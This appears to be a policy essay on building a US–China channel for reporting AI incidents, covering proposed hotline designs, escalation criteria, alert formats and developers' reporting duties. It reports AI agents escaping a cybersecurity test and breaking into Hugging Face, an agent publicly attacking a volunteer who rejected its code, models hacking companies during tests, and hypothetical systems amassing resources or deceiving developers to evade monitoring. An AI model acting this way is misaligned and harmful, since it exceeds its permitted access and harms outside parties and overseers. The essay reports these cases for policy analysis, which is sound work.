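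China would have much more reason for suspicion if the same thing happened to one of its ministries. Investigators would trace the intrusion to an American company's computers and then have to decide whether it was an accident or an intelligence operation using the company as cover. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that the two countries share no criteria for when an incident warrants notice and no understanding of how to respond. According to EconoTimes, he thinks this makes it easier to misread a technical event as an attack.

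A message from Washington would help only if Beijing believed it. Beijing could readily accept an admission that an American model was responsible, because governments rarely volunteer such things. It would find it harder to believe that nobody had ordered the intrusion. A warning sent a week after Chinese engineers discovered the intrusion would look like an excuse, but one sent before they had noticed anything would be fairly good evidence of an accident, because a spy has no reason to announce a break-in that nobody has found.

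Chow reported in July that some former American officials make a different argument, that safety talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. The argument may persuade sceptics in Washington, but making it publicly is awkward because it gives Chinese officials who read it one more reason to reveal little.

Others think the routine matters more than the content. Kelly and colleagues argue that the two governments need "a habit of talking" before their first AI crisis, and the weekly calls between the Indian and Pakistani armies support their argument. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, told the Associated Press that the summit's emphasis on working-level contacts was an attempt to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". Officials need to keep using a channel even after the leaders who announced it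 have fallen out.

### The case against

Some in Washington worry that China will use safety talks to slow down the United States, the leader in AI. Before the summit, Trump called fears that AI threatens humanity's existence a "sick conspiracy" meant to give China an advantage. When Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for stricter regulation and US–Chinese cooperation, Chinese officials and state-backed media dismissed his warnings as "fearmongering" designed to help the United States.

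This objection has some force against talks that move on to limits on AI development, but much less against an incident channel, because a company can report an accident and keep training its next model. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, makes roughly this distinction. He supports talks with China but says that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reported. In Shenzhen, Trump again opposed global rules for AI while Xi asked for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

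Leaked secrets are a more practical problem. To explain an incident, a government has to describe what its model did, which reveals something about what the model can do. Suppose an American agent escaped from a test by exploiting an unknown flaw in common software. A full report would reveal to China both the flaw and the model's ability to find such flaws by itself. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution in Washington, suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could hinder even these. His approach seems right for a first step, but the other government may dismiss a notice that leaves out every secret. Russian officials dismissed the first American message about election hacking in 2016 as too vague to investigate.

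Sceptics also fear that Beijing will ask for something in return, most likely access to advanced chips. It has linked the two subjects before, in Geneva, and they may be more closely linked now because some of the same officials are negotiating on AI and tariffs. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Analysts interviewed for CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new curbs to test the improvement in relations. Bessent said that commercial competition would not affect the understanding on military AI. There is no public sign that Beijing has demanded concessions for the incident channel. But it has suspended military channels over arms sales and a politician's visit to Taiwan, so it could plausibly suspend this one over chips.

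The most serious objection is that the channel could give false reassurance. American officials who expect a warning from Beijing may watch Chinese systems less carefully, although neither text obliges anyone to send one. The channel could also make misattribution more likely. At present, Chinese engineers who find an American AI agent in their network have no reason to think that Washington would have told them about an accident. Once a channel exists, they may expect a message and take its absence as a sign that the intrusion was deliberate, when the American company might not have noticed yet or might not have told its government. Both governments would interpret silence more safely if they knew what the other had promised to report, so this risk is a reason to settle the details quickly rather than to have no channel.

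### What Chinese commentators want from it

The most detailed Chinese list of demands comes from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster. The account has no official standing but often reflects official thinking. It cited people involved in the Chinese negotiations, who said that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to discuss specific questions in November.

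Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (2026) proposes three subjects for the November US–China dialogue on AI. The two sides would first agree on how to classify and grade AI risks, including what counts as a major risk and which model behaviours amount to a serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen if a government fails to report one. Finally, they would place AI in a wider framework, with full Chinese participation and a voice for more countries.

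The second demand is close to what American critics say is missing. Yuyuan Tantian argues that the arrangement must not remain a verbal agreement, and that without reports the two sides cannot build the record of cases they need to understand how the risks are changing. On military hotlines, by contrast, China has preferred to keep everything voluntary. Beijing may favor reporting here because it expects most of the early reports to come from American companies, which have the strongest models. If so, it would learn more from a strict reporting rule than it revealed. Its support might weaken if Chinese models began to cause as many incidents.

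The demand to include more countries will be much harder for Washington to accept. Kratsios has rejected what he calls "a globalist scheme of control", and the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI. An incident channel can work without other countries, so the negotiators could set this demand aside. Penalties for failing to report are a harder case, since they would make voluntary reporting mandatory. To impose a penalty, the two governments would also have to agree that one of them had known about an incident and not reported it, which neither is likely to admit.

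Abiri wants the talks to move on to what developers must do before they release a system. This overlaps with Bessent's plan to compare testing methods but goes further, because Bessent offered only to exchange good practices. Comparing tests would still help the incident channel, because two governments that measure dangerous behaviour in the same way would find it easier to agree on when a model has gone badly wrong.

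Yuyuan Tantian also interviewed Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who expected cooperation at the federal level to be slow and suggested that California could go first. OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered there, so the state's rules on reporting incidents could affect what Washington learns and how soon. But the US Constitution bars states from making agreements with a foreign power without Congress's consent, and California could not tell Beijing whether an intrusion had been an American military operation.

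## Proposed designs for AI channels between governments

The September 2026 agreement did not specify what should trigger an alert about an AI incident, which office should send it or how soon the other side should reply. Several researchers had already published designs for such a channel. The designs differ mainly in how much they would require of the two governments.

### The main proposals

In June 2024, less than three weeks after American and Chinese officials met in Geneva, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) proposed two measures based on Cold War precedents. The two countries would open a hotline for civilian and military AI, or explicitly agree to discuss AI incidents on their existing hotlines. They would also sign an agreement modeled on the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents. The new agreement could require notice of large training runs and new AI-enabled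 military systems.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, has published two newer designs. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Elmgren and Koh, came out soon after President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. It recommends a voluntary channel between civilian agencies that would carry only technical facts about incidents. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, proposes a standing series of meetings to agree on definitions, share information routinely, set up procedures for notifying each other, and review incidents afterwards.

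The Institute for Security and Technology works on both diplomacy and equipment. Kelly and colleagues write about the AI channel there, and a separate project, CATALINK, aims to give nuclear powers an extra network for crisis messages.

| Design | What it would do | Who would take part | Main model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI incidents hotline | Carry urgent messages about civilian and military AI | The US and China, perhaps over existing lines | The 1963 hotline and the 1971 accidents agreement |
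| Incident notification channel | Carry voluntary technical notices | Civilian agencies in both countries | Nuclear, cyber and public health notification |
| AI Risk and Incident Dialogue | Write definitions and procedures, and review incidents | A coordinating group with civilian, military and industry subgroups | The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) |
| CATALINK | Keep messages moving when other networks fail | Nuclear powers | Mesh networks |

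The two designs from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy fit together fairly well, since governments could use the dialogue to write the channel's rules. The designs differ on military involvement, though Karson Elmgren helped write both. Elmgren and Koh want civilian agencies to run the channel because political shocks tend to disrupt military contacts first. Godek and Elmgren include military subgroups, and would adapt the MMCA and the Defense Telephone Link to handle military AI in the physical world, such as a stray drone.

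The MMCA is an odd model for a crisis arrangement, since Beijing cancelled its meetings in 2022. Godek and Elmgren cite it as evidence that the two countries can sustain a dialogue if the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in attending. That lesson is reasonable for the slow work of agreeing on definitions, but it gives little reason to expect anyone to answer a call during a crisis.

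MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, think even this is too ambitious. They want technical experts to compare how they test models and reduce risks, and to leave bargaining and red lines until the two sides trust each other more. Their version of a hotline is a possible promise to get in touch between meetings if something urgent happens. Their caution makes sense for limits on AI development, but reporting an accident doesn't restrict what either side can develop. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classifies the September agreement as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other, rather than as arms control.

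### Which events should trigger an alert

Elmgren and Koh define an AI incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. They exclude slow problems, such as a model whose performance gradually declines, and clearly hostile acts by a state, which governments would take up elsewhere.

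Excluding hostile acts keeps accusations of spying off the channel, but officials often do not know in the first hours whether an incident was hostile. Chinese engineers who find an American AI agent in a ministry's network may suspect the CIA. If they conclude that the incident is therefore excluded, they will never ask the most important question, which is whether the US government was responsible. A safer rule would let either side use the channel until it has good evidence that the other government was responsible.

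Ruhl's proposal to give notice of training runs is weaker. Notice of a missile launch prevents alarm, because the other side's radar will detect the missile anyway. A rival cannot easily detect a training run and is unlikely to mistake one for an attack, so the notice would mainly reveal how far ahead or behind the sender was. Ruhl also relied on a US executive order that required companies to report such runs to the government, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. Notice of a new autonomous vessel in the South China Sea is closer to the missile case, since the other navy might encounter the vessel.

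The most detailed attempt to define a trigger is a set of eight criteria that researchers published in 2026 as a common test for when an AI incident in one country needs an international response. An official works through the criteria in order, then refers the incident for international coordination, sends other countries an alert, or discards it.

| Step | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Did an AI system help cause the incident? | If clearly not, discard |
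| 2 | Is the system within scope? | If not, discard |
| 3 | Did AI give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon? Did someone steal a dangerous model, with no confirmed containment? Does the developer lack a confirmed ability to correct or stop a system? | If yes to any, escalate |
| 4 | Does the incident share a cause with other recent ones? | If yes, judge them together |
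| 5a | Has it done harm in a recognised category? | If not, go to step 6 |
| 5b | Is the harm in any category "severe" or "catastrophic", the top two of five levels? | If yes, escalate |
| 6 | Does containing it, or responding to its spread, need other countries? | If yes, escalate |
| 7 | Has it done permanent harm with consequences abroad? | If yes, escalate |
| 8 | Was it a near miss that could have been severe, from a fault that other systems may share? | If yes, alert; if not, discard |

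Step 3 is the most useful for a hotline because it applies even when no harm has occurred yet. A developer can know that someone has stolen a model without learning what the thief does with it. The idea comes partly from global health rules, which require countries to report a few diseases, such as smallpox, however mild the outbreak.

At step 4, "recent" means within about 30 days if the incidents share a technical component, 60 if people were using different systems in similar ways, and 90 if different models showed the same bad behaviour. Step 5a has ten categories of harm, from physical injury to damage to democratic norms.

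Step 7 uses a measure called *D*, the share of the change that nobody can undo. *D* is 0 if everything can be undone and 1 if nothing can. Officials estimate it separately for stopping the harmful process, regaining control of the system, restoring the technology and restoring society. If someone has poisoned a model's training data, for example, blocking the source may stop the poisoning, so *D* for the process is near 0. But the developer may have to retrain the model, which can be so costly that *D* for the technology is close to 1. If nobody can regain control of a system, *D* is automatically 1 for the technology and for society.

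Nobody knows *D* on the first day, so officials start with the highest value that the early evidence allows and revise it later. The reasoning comes from environmental economics, where keeping options open has a value of its own if damage may be permanent and more information is coming. But early evidence rules out very little, so with this approach almost any serious incident will look irreversible in its first hours.

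### Ten incidents, and two of them step by step

The researchers tried the criteria on ten cases. They escalated five, sent an alert for two and discarded three.

| Incident | Result | Deciding step |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers linked to the Chinese state use Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage (2025) | Escalate | 5b |
| Users of xAI's Grok make sexualised images of real people, including children (2026) | Escalate | 6 |
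| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, leaves its database exposed (2026) | Alert | 8 |
| Chatbot users suffer psychological harm (2025 onwards) | Escalate | 6 |
| An AI coding agent publicly attacks a programmer (2026) | Alert | 8 |
| Indian police foil an alleged ricin plot (2025) | Discard | 1 |
| Israel reportedly uses AI to choose targets in Gaza (2024) | Discard | 2 |
| OpenAI allegedly does not report violent chats before a school shooting in Canada (2026) | Discard | 1 |
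| Russian military intelligence funds an AI-assisted influence campaign (2024–2026) | Escalate | 5b |
| A network linked to Russian intelligence plants disinformation for AI models to learn from (2024 onwards) | Escalate | 5b |

The espionage case and the coding agent case are the most relevant to a US–China channel. In the espionage case, the hackers used Claude Code, a programming agent, against critical infrastructure in several countries. The agent found weaknesses and extracted data largely by itself, and people stepped in only at key points. In the other case, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun proposed a change to Matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing graphs. After a volunteer rejected the change, the agent researched him and published a blog post accusing him of bias.

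| Step | Espionage with Claude Code | Coding agent's attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI a cause? | Yes, with high confidence | Yes, with high confidence |
| 2. In scope? | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Immediate trigger? | No, because Anthropic kept control of the model | No, because the developer could supposedly still intervene |
| 4. Part of a pattern? | No | No |
| 5a. Recognised harm? | Yes, to infrastructure and privacy | Yes, to reputation |
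| 5b. Severe? | Yes, level 4, so escalate | No, level 2 or 3 |
| 6. Other countries needed? | – | No |
| 7. Permanent harm abroad? | – | No |
| 8. Serious near miss? | – | Yes, so alert |

If Washington applied these criteria to the espionage case in its channel with Beijing, it would send China an urgent notice about what it believed was a Chinese operation. The researchers deliberately left intent out of the criteria because officials can rarely establish it in time and a dangerous outbreak needs a response whether or not someone started it. Leaving intent out works among countries that want to contain the same problem, but two rivals also need the rule that Elmgren and Koh suggest, which would send this case to other channels.

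The severity rating is also open to doubt. Copying information, as spies do, is not obviously "infrastructure damage". Outsiders also could not verify the main claims, because Anthropic had built the model, detected the operation, investigated it and published the account.

The coding agent case shows a problem with step 3, which depends on whether the developer lacks a *confirmed* ability to stop the system. Nobody had identified the agent's operator or the model behind it, so nobody could have confirmed much about the developer's ability to stop it. On a strict reading, a rude blog post should have gone straight to international escalation. The researchers avoided that result by assuming that someone could intervene, but another official might not have made that assumption.

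The same difficulty would arise in a more serious case. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Tsinghua CISS, a security institute in Beijing, sees the incident as a reason for the two countries to keep talking. A developer that has not yet noticed such a break-in cannot confirm that it can stop the agents, but it has no reason to check whether it can.

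Elsewhere the researchers do not follow their own rules. Their proposed step 2 excludes no domains, yet they discarded the Israeli case, which they rated the most severe of the ten, because it was military. Step 1 keeps a case open if AI's role is uncertain, yet they discarded the ricin plot, in which nobody had established whether the suspect used AI. They also rate the psychological harm at level 4 in one place and below level 4 in another.

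Step 6 seems too easy to satisfy, because confirmed harm in two countries is enough, however slight. A shopping assistant that overcharged one customer in Ohio and another in Ontario would qualify. Use of a line between Washington and Beijing would depend mainly on step 3 and a high threshold at step 5b. Other incidents could go into ordinary reports, which would also give the duty officers practice.

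### Which office sends and receives

Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department run the American end, with technical support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main contact for AI developers. The State Department already runs the American Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which has a diplomat as director and a senior military officer as deputy. An AI version could have a deputy from CAISI.

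One proposal for China's end of the channel would pair the foreign ministry with the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI and assesses models before release. The agency's technical staff might then receive a notice before it goes up the political chain. But the agency is a Communist Party body as well as a state one, and its officials may be no freer than army officers to talk to Americans without permission. They would need standing authority at least to acknowledge a message and pass it to engineers.

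Neither Washington nor Beijing has an obvious office to run an AI channel. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American bodies that could contribute, from the Treasury to the National Security Agency, but none is clearly in charge of reducing AI risks with China. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Sheehan chooses the Chinese office according to the subject. Vice Premier He Lifeng is the natural counterpart for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, while the Cyberspace Administration suits talks on testing and standards, and the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, suits talks on AI policy as a whole.

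Choosing officials by subject works for scheduled talks, where a mismatch between delegations wastes a meeting. MacCarthy and Schonander blame such a mismatch for the poor results in Geneva in 2024, when the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. But an alert at three in the morning has to go to a single contact point, before anyone knows what the subject is.

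Another weakness of civilian offices is that a State Department or CAISI officer may not know about a secret American cyber operation, so even a sincere denial from that officer would be weak evidence that the United States was not responsible. Elmgren and Koh keep attribution off the channel, so the duty officer at least doesn't have to guess. Beijing would have to ask someone more senior whether Washington had ordered an operation.

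### What the first message should contain

For a standard form, Elmgren and Koh point to three existing schemes: the OECD's common reporting framework for AI incidents, the AI Incident Database, and a harm framework from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. People mostly use such schemes to classify incidents after they happen. China does not belong to the OECD and may want a form it helped write.

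A duty officer needs something shorter. The 1986 nuclear accident convention is a better guide, since it separates the first facts from the details that follow. The escalation criteria add the idea of stating how sure the sender is. For an American test agent that has escaped and reached Chinese computers, a first message might look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Event | An AI agent left a company's test environment and entered outside networks |
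| Time and place | When it left, and the network addresses it used and reached |
| Certainty | AI involvement confirmed; number of systems affected unknown |
| Status | Some copies may still be running |
| Action so far | The company has cut off the agent's computing accounts |
| Suggested action | Block the listed addresses and preserve activity records |
| Follow-up | Name of the duty officer; next update in one hour |

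The addresses matter most, because omitting them from the American message of October 2016 gave Russian officials a reason to dismiss it. This form leaves out how the agent escaped, a detail that could reveal an unknown flaw in widely used software. If the same flaw exposed Chinese hospitals, Washington would have to choose between keeping it secret and helping the hospitals fix it, and no form can settle that choice in advance.

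### How fast a reply is due

Ruhl imagines situations in which the two governments have only minutes to avert a catastrophe. Experts in The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* give a similar warning, and the proposals include a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI. The Defense Telephone Link is far too slow for such situations. Elmgren and Koh point out that it requires 48 hours' notice of a call. In a crisis the caller can skip the notice, but the other side still has 24 hours to answer the request.

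Governments often need more than a few minutes to answer a crisis message. Even on the last morning of the Six-Day War, President Johnson needed up to 45 minutes to approve a reply, and Chinese leaders have often taken days. If governments had a strict deadline for a full answer, they would probably either miss it or send a reply with no substance.

A better approach is to separate confirming receipt from replying. A machine can confirm delivery in seconds. Within perhaps 15 minutes, a duty officer can confirm that a person has read the message and passed it to the engineers who can use it. The engineers should confirm receipt too, because the Norwegian rocket notice of 1995 got lost after reaching the Russian foreign ministry. These confirmations don't commit a government to a position. The considered reply can take hours, provided the first message gave the engineers enough information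 to start work before it arrives.

### Checking a claim without exposing secrets

The September agreement does not provide for verification, as Lonergan points out, but the recipient can still check much of a message. If Washington lists the network addresses its AI agent reached and when, Chinese engineers can compare the list with their own records, much as Soviet radar operators could compare Kennedy's account of the lost plane with their tracks. An accurate list makes the rest of the message more believable, but it does not prove that nobody ordered the intrusion, since a spy agency would also know which addresses it had reached.

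A standard cryptographic tool, the hash function, could help with the records that a government is unwilling to send. It turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, its hash. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the hash to the file. The two governments could use it like this:

1. American officials collect the company's activity log, add some random characters so that nobody can guess the contents, and calculate the hash.
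2. They send the hash with the alert and keep the log.
3. Weeks later, at a joint review, they show the log to Chinese experts.
4. The Chinese experts calculate the hash themselves. If it matches, nobody has altered the log since the night of the alert.

If the officials hash each entry separately, they can show some and withhold others. The match would not prove that the log was honest to begin with, but anyone forging it on the first night would have to make it agree with traces in Chinese networks that the forger might not have seen. This comparison would fit naturally into the joint review that Godek and Elmgren propose, and each successful comparison would make the next alert easier to believe.

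### If nobody answers

Most of the designs rely on preventing governments from ignoring or boycotting the channel. Elmgren and Koh want frequent routine exchanges to keep it in working order. They think the best protection against a boycott is for both governments to see roughly equal benefit in the channel, and they see some movement in that direction. Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which found previously unknown software flaws, alarmed officials in Washington and experts in China, and China's 2025 emergency response plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. Ruhl admits that China has ignored hotlines before and hopes that using them more will make it a habit for both sides.

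A written channel limits the damage when the other government doesn't reply, because the message still arrives. The sender can keep sending updates, try a second office agreed in advance, and have its embassy deliver a copy. In an ordinary accident that may be enough, since the Chinese engineers would have the addresses to block even if their government never replied.

The harder case is when the sender needs help. Suppose an escaped American AI agent has copied itself to rented servers in Shanghai. Only the Chinese authorities can lawfully switch them off. If they do not answer, American officials might be tempted to break into the servers and delete the copies, which would look exactly like an attack to Chinese defenders. The two governments should agree beforehand that an unanswered request does not give the sender permission to act. Officials might still be tempted, but the consequences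 of breaking in would be clearer.

### What differs from nuclear cases

A missile has an owner, a launch site and a flight time of up to half an hour, but an AI incident may have none of these. *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026) compares AI risk to a pathogen instead, which fits several of the problems better. A country with an outbreak may not know where it began, and it warns its neighbours because the disease may spread to them, not because it has done anything to them.

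The government that sends an AI alert may also be a victim that doesn't know the cause. Chinese developers publish almost all their models for anyone to download and modify, as MacCarthy and Schonander note, so a harmful system could be a Chinese model that someone in Brazil has altered and is running on American servers. In that case, neither Washington nor Beijing would have much to admit. Several systems can also fail together because they share a component or because one passes bad information to the next. In such cases, an early message of "we are seeing this too" could be more valuable than an explanation, because each government would learn that the other was probably not the attacker.

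Ruhl describes a scenario in which a leading laboratory outside the United States and China has trained a powerful AI system. The system starts to build up resources on the world's stock markets and tries to get into critical infrastructure. China finds out and calls Washington. The two governments could share what they know and agree not to blame each other, but the people who could stop the system work for neither of them. A bilateral channel therefore needs at least a list of whom to call in other countries with advanced laboratories.

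The channel itself may also be unsafe. An intruder who could forge messages might send Beijing a confession in Washington's name, or a false all-clear during a real attack. The usual defence is a digital signature. The sender signs with a secret key, and the recipient checks the signature with a matching public key that the two sides have exchanged in person. A signature does not help if the intruder controls the computer that signs. AI models can now find software flaws that no human has noticed, so the terminals should be on isolated machines, and a duty officer who receives an extraordinary message should confirm it by a different route before acting.

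Governments may also choose to use AI in the channel itself. *Strengthening Nuclear Crisis Communications* (Steins, 2025) summarises a 2024 workshop at which a participant with experience of the American risk reduction center described efforts to use AI to monitor threats and improve translation. This could save minutes, but it would be unwise to depend on a model to translate a message about its own fault, so the center would still need human translators.

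CATALINK addresses a different failure, the loss of the network. The idea dates from an October 2019 workshop reported by Technology for Global Security and Nautilus Institute (2024). CATALINK would use a mesh network, in which many wireless devices relay data to one another, so messages can take another route if some devices fail. Emergency workers used such networks in lower Manhattan after the attacks of 11 September 2001 disabled the usual systems. CATALINK would run permanently and worldwide, supplementing existing hotlines.

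CATALINK would be valuable if an AI incident took down telephone or internet services, which is more likely than a nuclear explosion. But adding devices gives an intruder more places to attack. CATALINK also would not solve the main US–China problem, since no American call to Beijing is known to have failed because of a broken cable.

### Channels with more than two countries

A multilateral AI channel could resemble the system health authorities already use to report outbreaks. Under the International Health Regulations, each country has a national office that assesses outbreaks and notifies the World Health Organization. An AI equivalent would link the bodies that handle national emergencies and include a central office to spot patterns. According to the paper that proposed the escalation criteria, only such an office could notice when different companies' models are failing in the same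 way. The paper also recommends that countries record in advance how well they could respond, so that others know which countries will need help.

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) offers some early support for such channels. It rated government capabilities against scenarios involving loss of control, seizures of power, biological weapons and cyberattacks. International joint action and the ability to mobilise institutions ranked near the top under almost every rule for setting priorities. But when only capabilities decisive enough to stop a crisis were counted, mobilising institutions qualified in 4 percent of scenarios, while containing AI systems already in use qualified in 32 percent. The pilot covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, each rated at most twice, so the numbers are rough. Still, it is plausible that coordination helps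 in most emergencies and that someone must also be able to switch the system off.

The objections to a wide network are mostly practical. Elmgren and Koh prefer two parties because each additional party makes coordination harder and brings its own political agenda. A government that hesitates to reveal a software flaw to one rival is unlikely to reveal it to fifty countries, some of which would exploit it before the others had fixed it. The Trump administration also rejects anything that resembles global governance of AI.

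MacCarthy and Schonander say the bilateral talks could grow into a wider network, provided that it has no regulatory role. They point to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which government testing bodies formed in November 2024. China was not a founding member, so for now the network cannot carry warnings between China and the United States, the two countries that most need them.

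A mixed arrangement seems more workable than either extreme. Washington and Beijing would keep their own line for facts they will share only with each other, and both would send a shorter notice to any country where the system might spread. The notice would list the addresses to block but leave out the flaw. Brazil, for example, could keep an agent out of a hospital in São Paulo without knowing how it escaped from a laboratory in California.

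## Connecting AI developers to governments across borders

The designs for an AI channel assume that the government sending an alert knows what has happened. A government usually knows when its own forces have launched a missile. But companies own most advanced AI models, the computers that run them and the records of what the models did. A duty officer in Washington can warn Beijing about an escaped AI agent only after someone at the company has noticed the escape and told the government, and the warning can stall at each step.

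| Step | What can stall it |
|---|---|
| The developer discovers the incident | Staff miss an alert or take it for a minor fault |
| The developer tells its own government | No law requires a report, or the company fears a lawsuit |
| That government tells a foreign government | Officials want to keep the information, or nobody has authority to send it |
| The foreign government tells its own developers and network operators | It suspects a trick, or keeps the warning among officials |

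### Who knew about the Hugging Face break-in

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents in July 2026 stalled at the first step. Most of the dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published afterwards.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its research network; on-call staff let the test continue |
| 5 July | After a second alert, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal service, and shut it down |
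| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 11–13 July | The agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | A third alert starts a new investigation at OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible and tells Hugging Face |
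| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to know about the intrusion. It detected and stopped the attack without help, KQED reported. The company wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had reported the attack to law enforcement. It knew that an AI agent had attacked it but didn't know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

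OpenAI acted quickly once it understood what had happened, but that took until a week after the attack ended. On 17 July, OpenAI and Hugging Face had been in contact about the break-in without realising that OpenAI's agents had caused it. (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates that contact to 16 July.) They made the connection by comparing evidence. OpenAI had found stolen Hugging Face credentials, two of which Hugging Face had already replaced, and Hugging Face's investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server.

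The European Commission is the only foreign authority known to have been told early. Its officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them about recent hacking incidents before the public knew (Foo, 2026). If so, OpenAI probably told the Commission within about a day of making the connection. It is less clear when OpenAI told the US government, and there is no sign that it told the Chinese government or any Chinese developer, who had no obvious need to know because Hugging Face is not Chinese.

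Anthropic's incidents took even longer to discover. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic's models had hacked three companies during tests, and that neither Anthropic nor the companies noticed until the last week of July. Anthropic notified the companies that Monday and published an account that Thursday.

These delays would be dangerous if the victim were a foreign government. Suppose OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese ministry on 11 July, and Beijing had asked Washington two days later whether the United States was responsible. American officials could have asked their intelligence agencies and OpenAI, and truthfully replied that nobody knew of the break-in. A week later OpenAI would have discovered that its agents were responsible, and the American reply would have looked like a lie. A fast government hotline would have done harm in this case by delivering a sincere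 but mistaken denial.

A better first reply would be that the US government had not, as far as officials could establish, ordered the intrusion, and that it was asking American developers to check their systems. For the check to work, Beijing would have to send details such as network addresses and server names, and Washington would need a way to pass them to every large developer within hours. Most proposals focus on warnings from developers, but questions from victims may be just as important, because a victim can notice an attack before the developer does.

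### What companies must report

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares the rules in China, Europe and the United States. The Chinese duties in the table come from the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025).

| Rule | What developers must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
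| New York, RAISE Act (signed December 2025) | "Critical safety incidents" | 72 hours |
| EU, AI Act | "Serious incidents" involving the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; under a voluntary code, two days for grave damage to critical infrastructure and five for serious cybersecurity breaches |
| China, Interim Measures on generative AI (August 2023) | Illegal content or misuse of a model | "Promptly" |
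| China, Deep Synthesis Provisions (January 2023) | Illegal or harmful synthetic content | "Timely" |

The American deadlines are less strict than they look because the definition of a critical safety incident is very narrow. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that California, New York and Illinois all use the same four categories. Three require actual harm, from bodily injury up to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, but only if the developer was not running a test designed to provoke that behaviour and the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

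The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so only the fourth category could apply. Arnold and Llerena think the case for applying it is weak, mainly because one break-in with limited damage hardly shows a greater risk of catastrophe. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's emergency office, also told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. OpenAI has since asked California for a stronger law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

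Escalation criteria that researchers proposed in 2026 call for an international response to the theft of a dangerous model, even if the model has not yet harmed anyone. But a developer in California that discovers such a theft does not have to tell the state unless the theft leads to serious harm. If the company does not report it, Washington will have nothing to share through an international channel.

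The state laws also require reports to include little more than the date and a short summary. Arnold and Llerena want agencies to have powers to investigate, and want companies to report any event that reveals unexpected abilities or a security failure. They would accept slower reports on incidents like the Hugging Face one, so that engineers can concentrate on repairs. That makes sense for learning lessons at home, but it would be too slow if the victim were in Beijing, where officials might decide within days who had attacked them. Arnold and Llerena's other suggestion, a brief notice at once and a full report later, would work in both cases.

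The European duty is broader but vaguer. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents and possible remedies to the Commission's AI Office, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A report does not count as an admission of wrongdoing. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models and fine a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the Commission has also opened a confidential tool for whistleblowers, which could help if a company's managers decide to conceal an incident.

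Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be. Some lawmakers and legal experts doubt that the Act adequately covers models still in testing, according to MLex (2026). If Bastians and Herbosch are right, the EU required an American company to report an incident that California did not require it to report.

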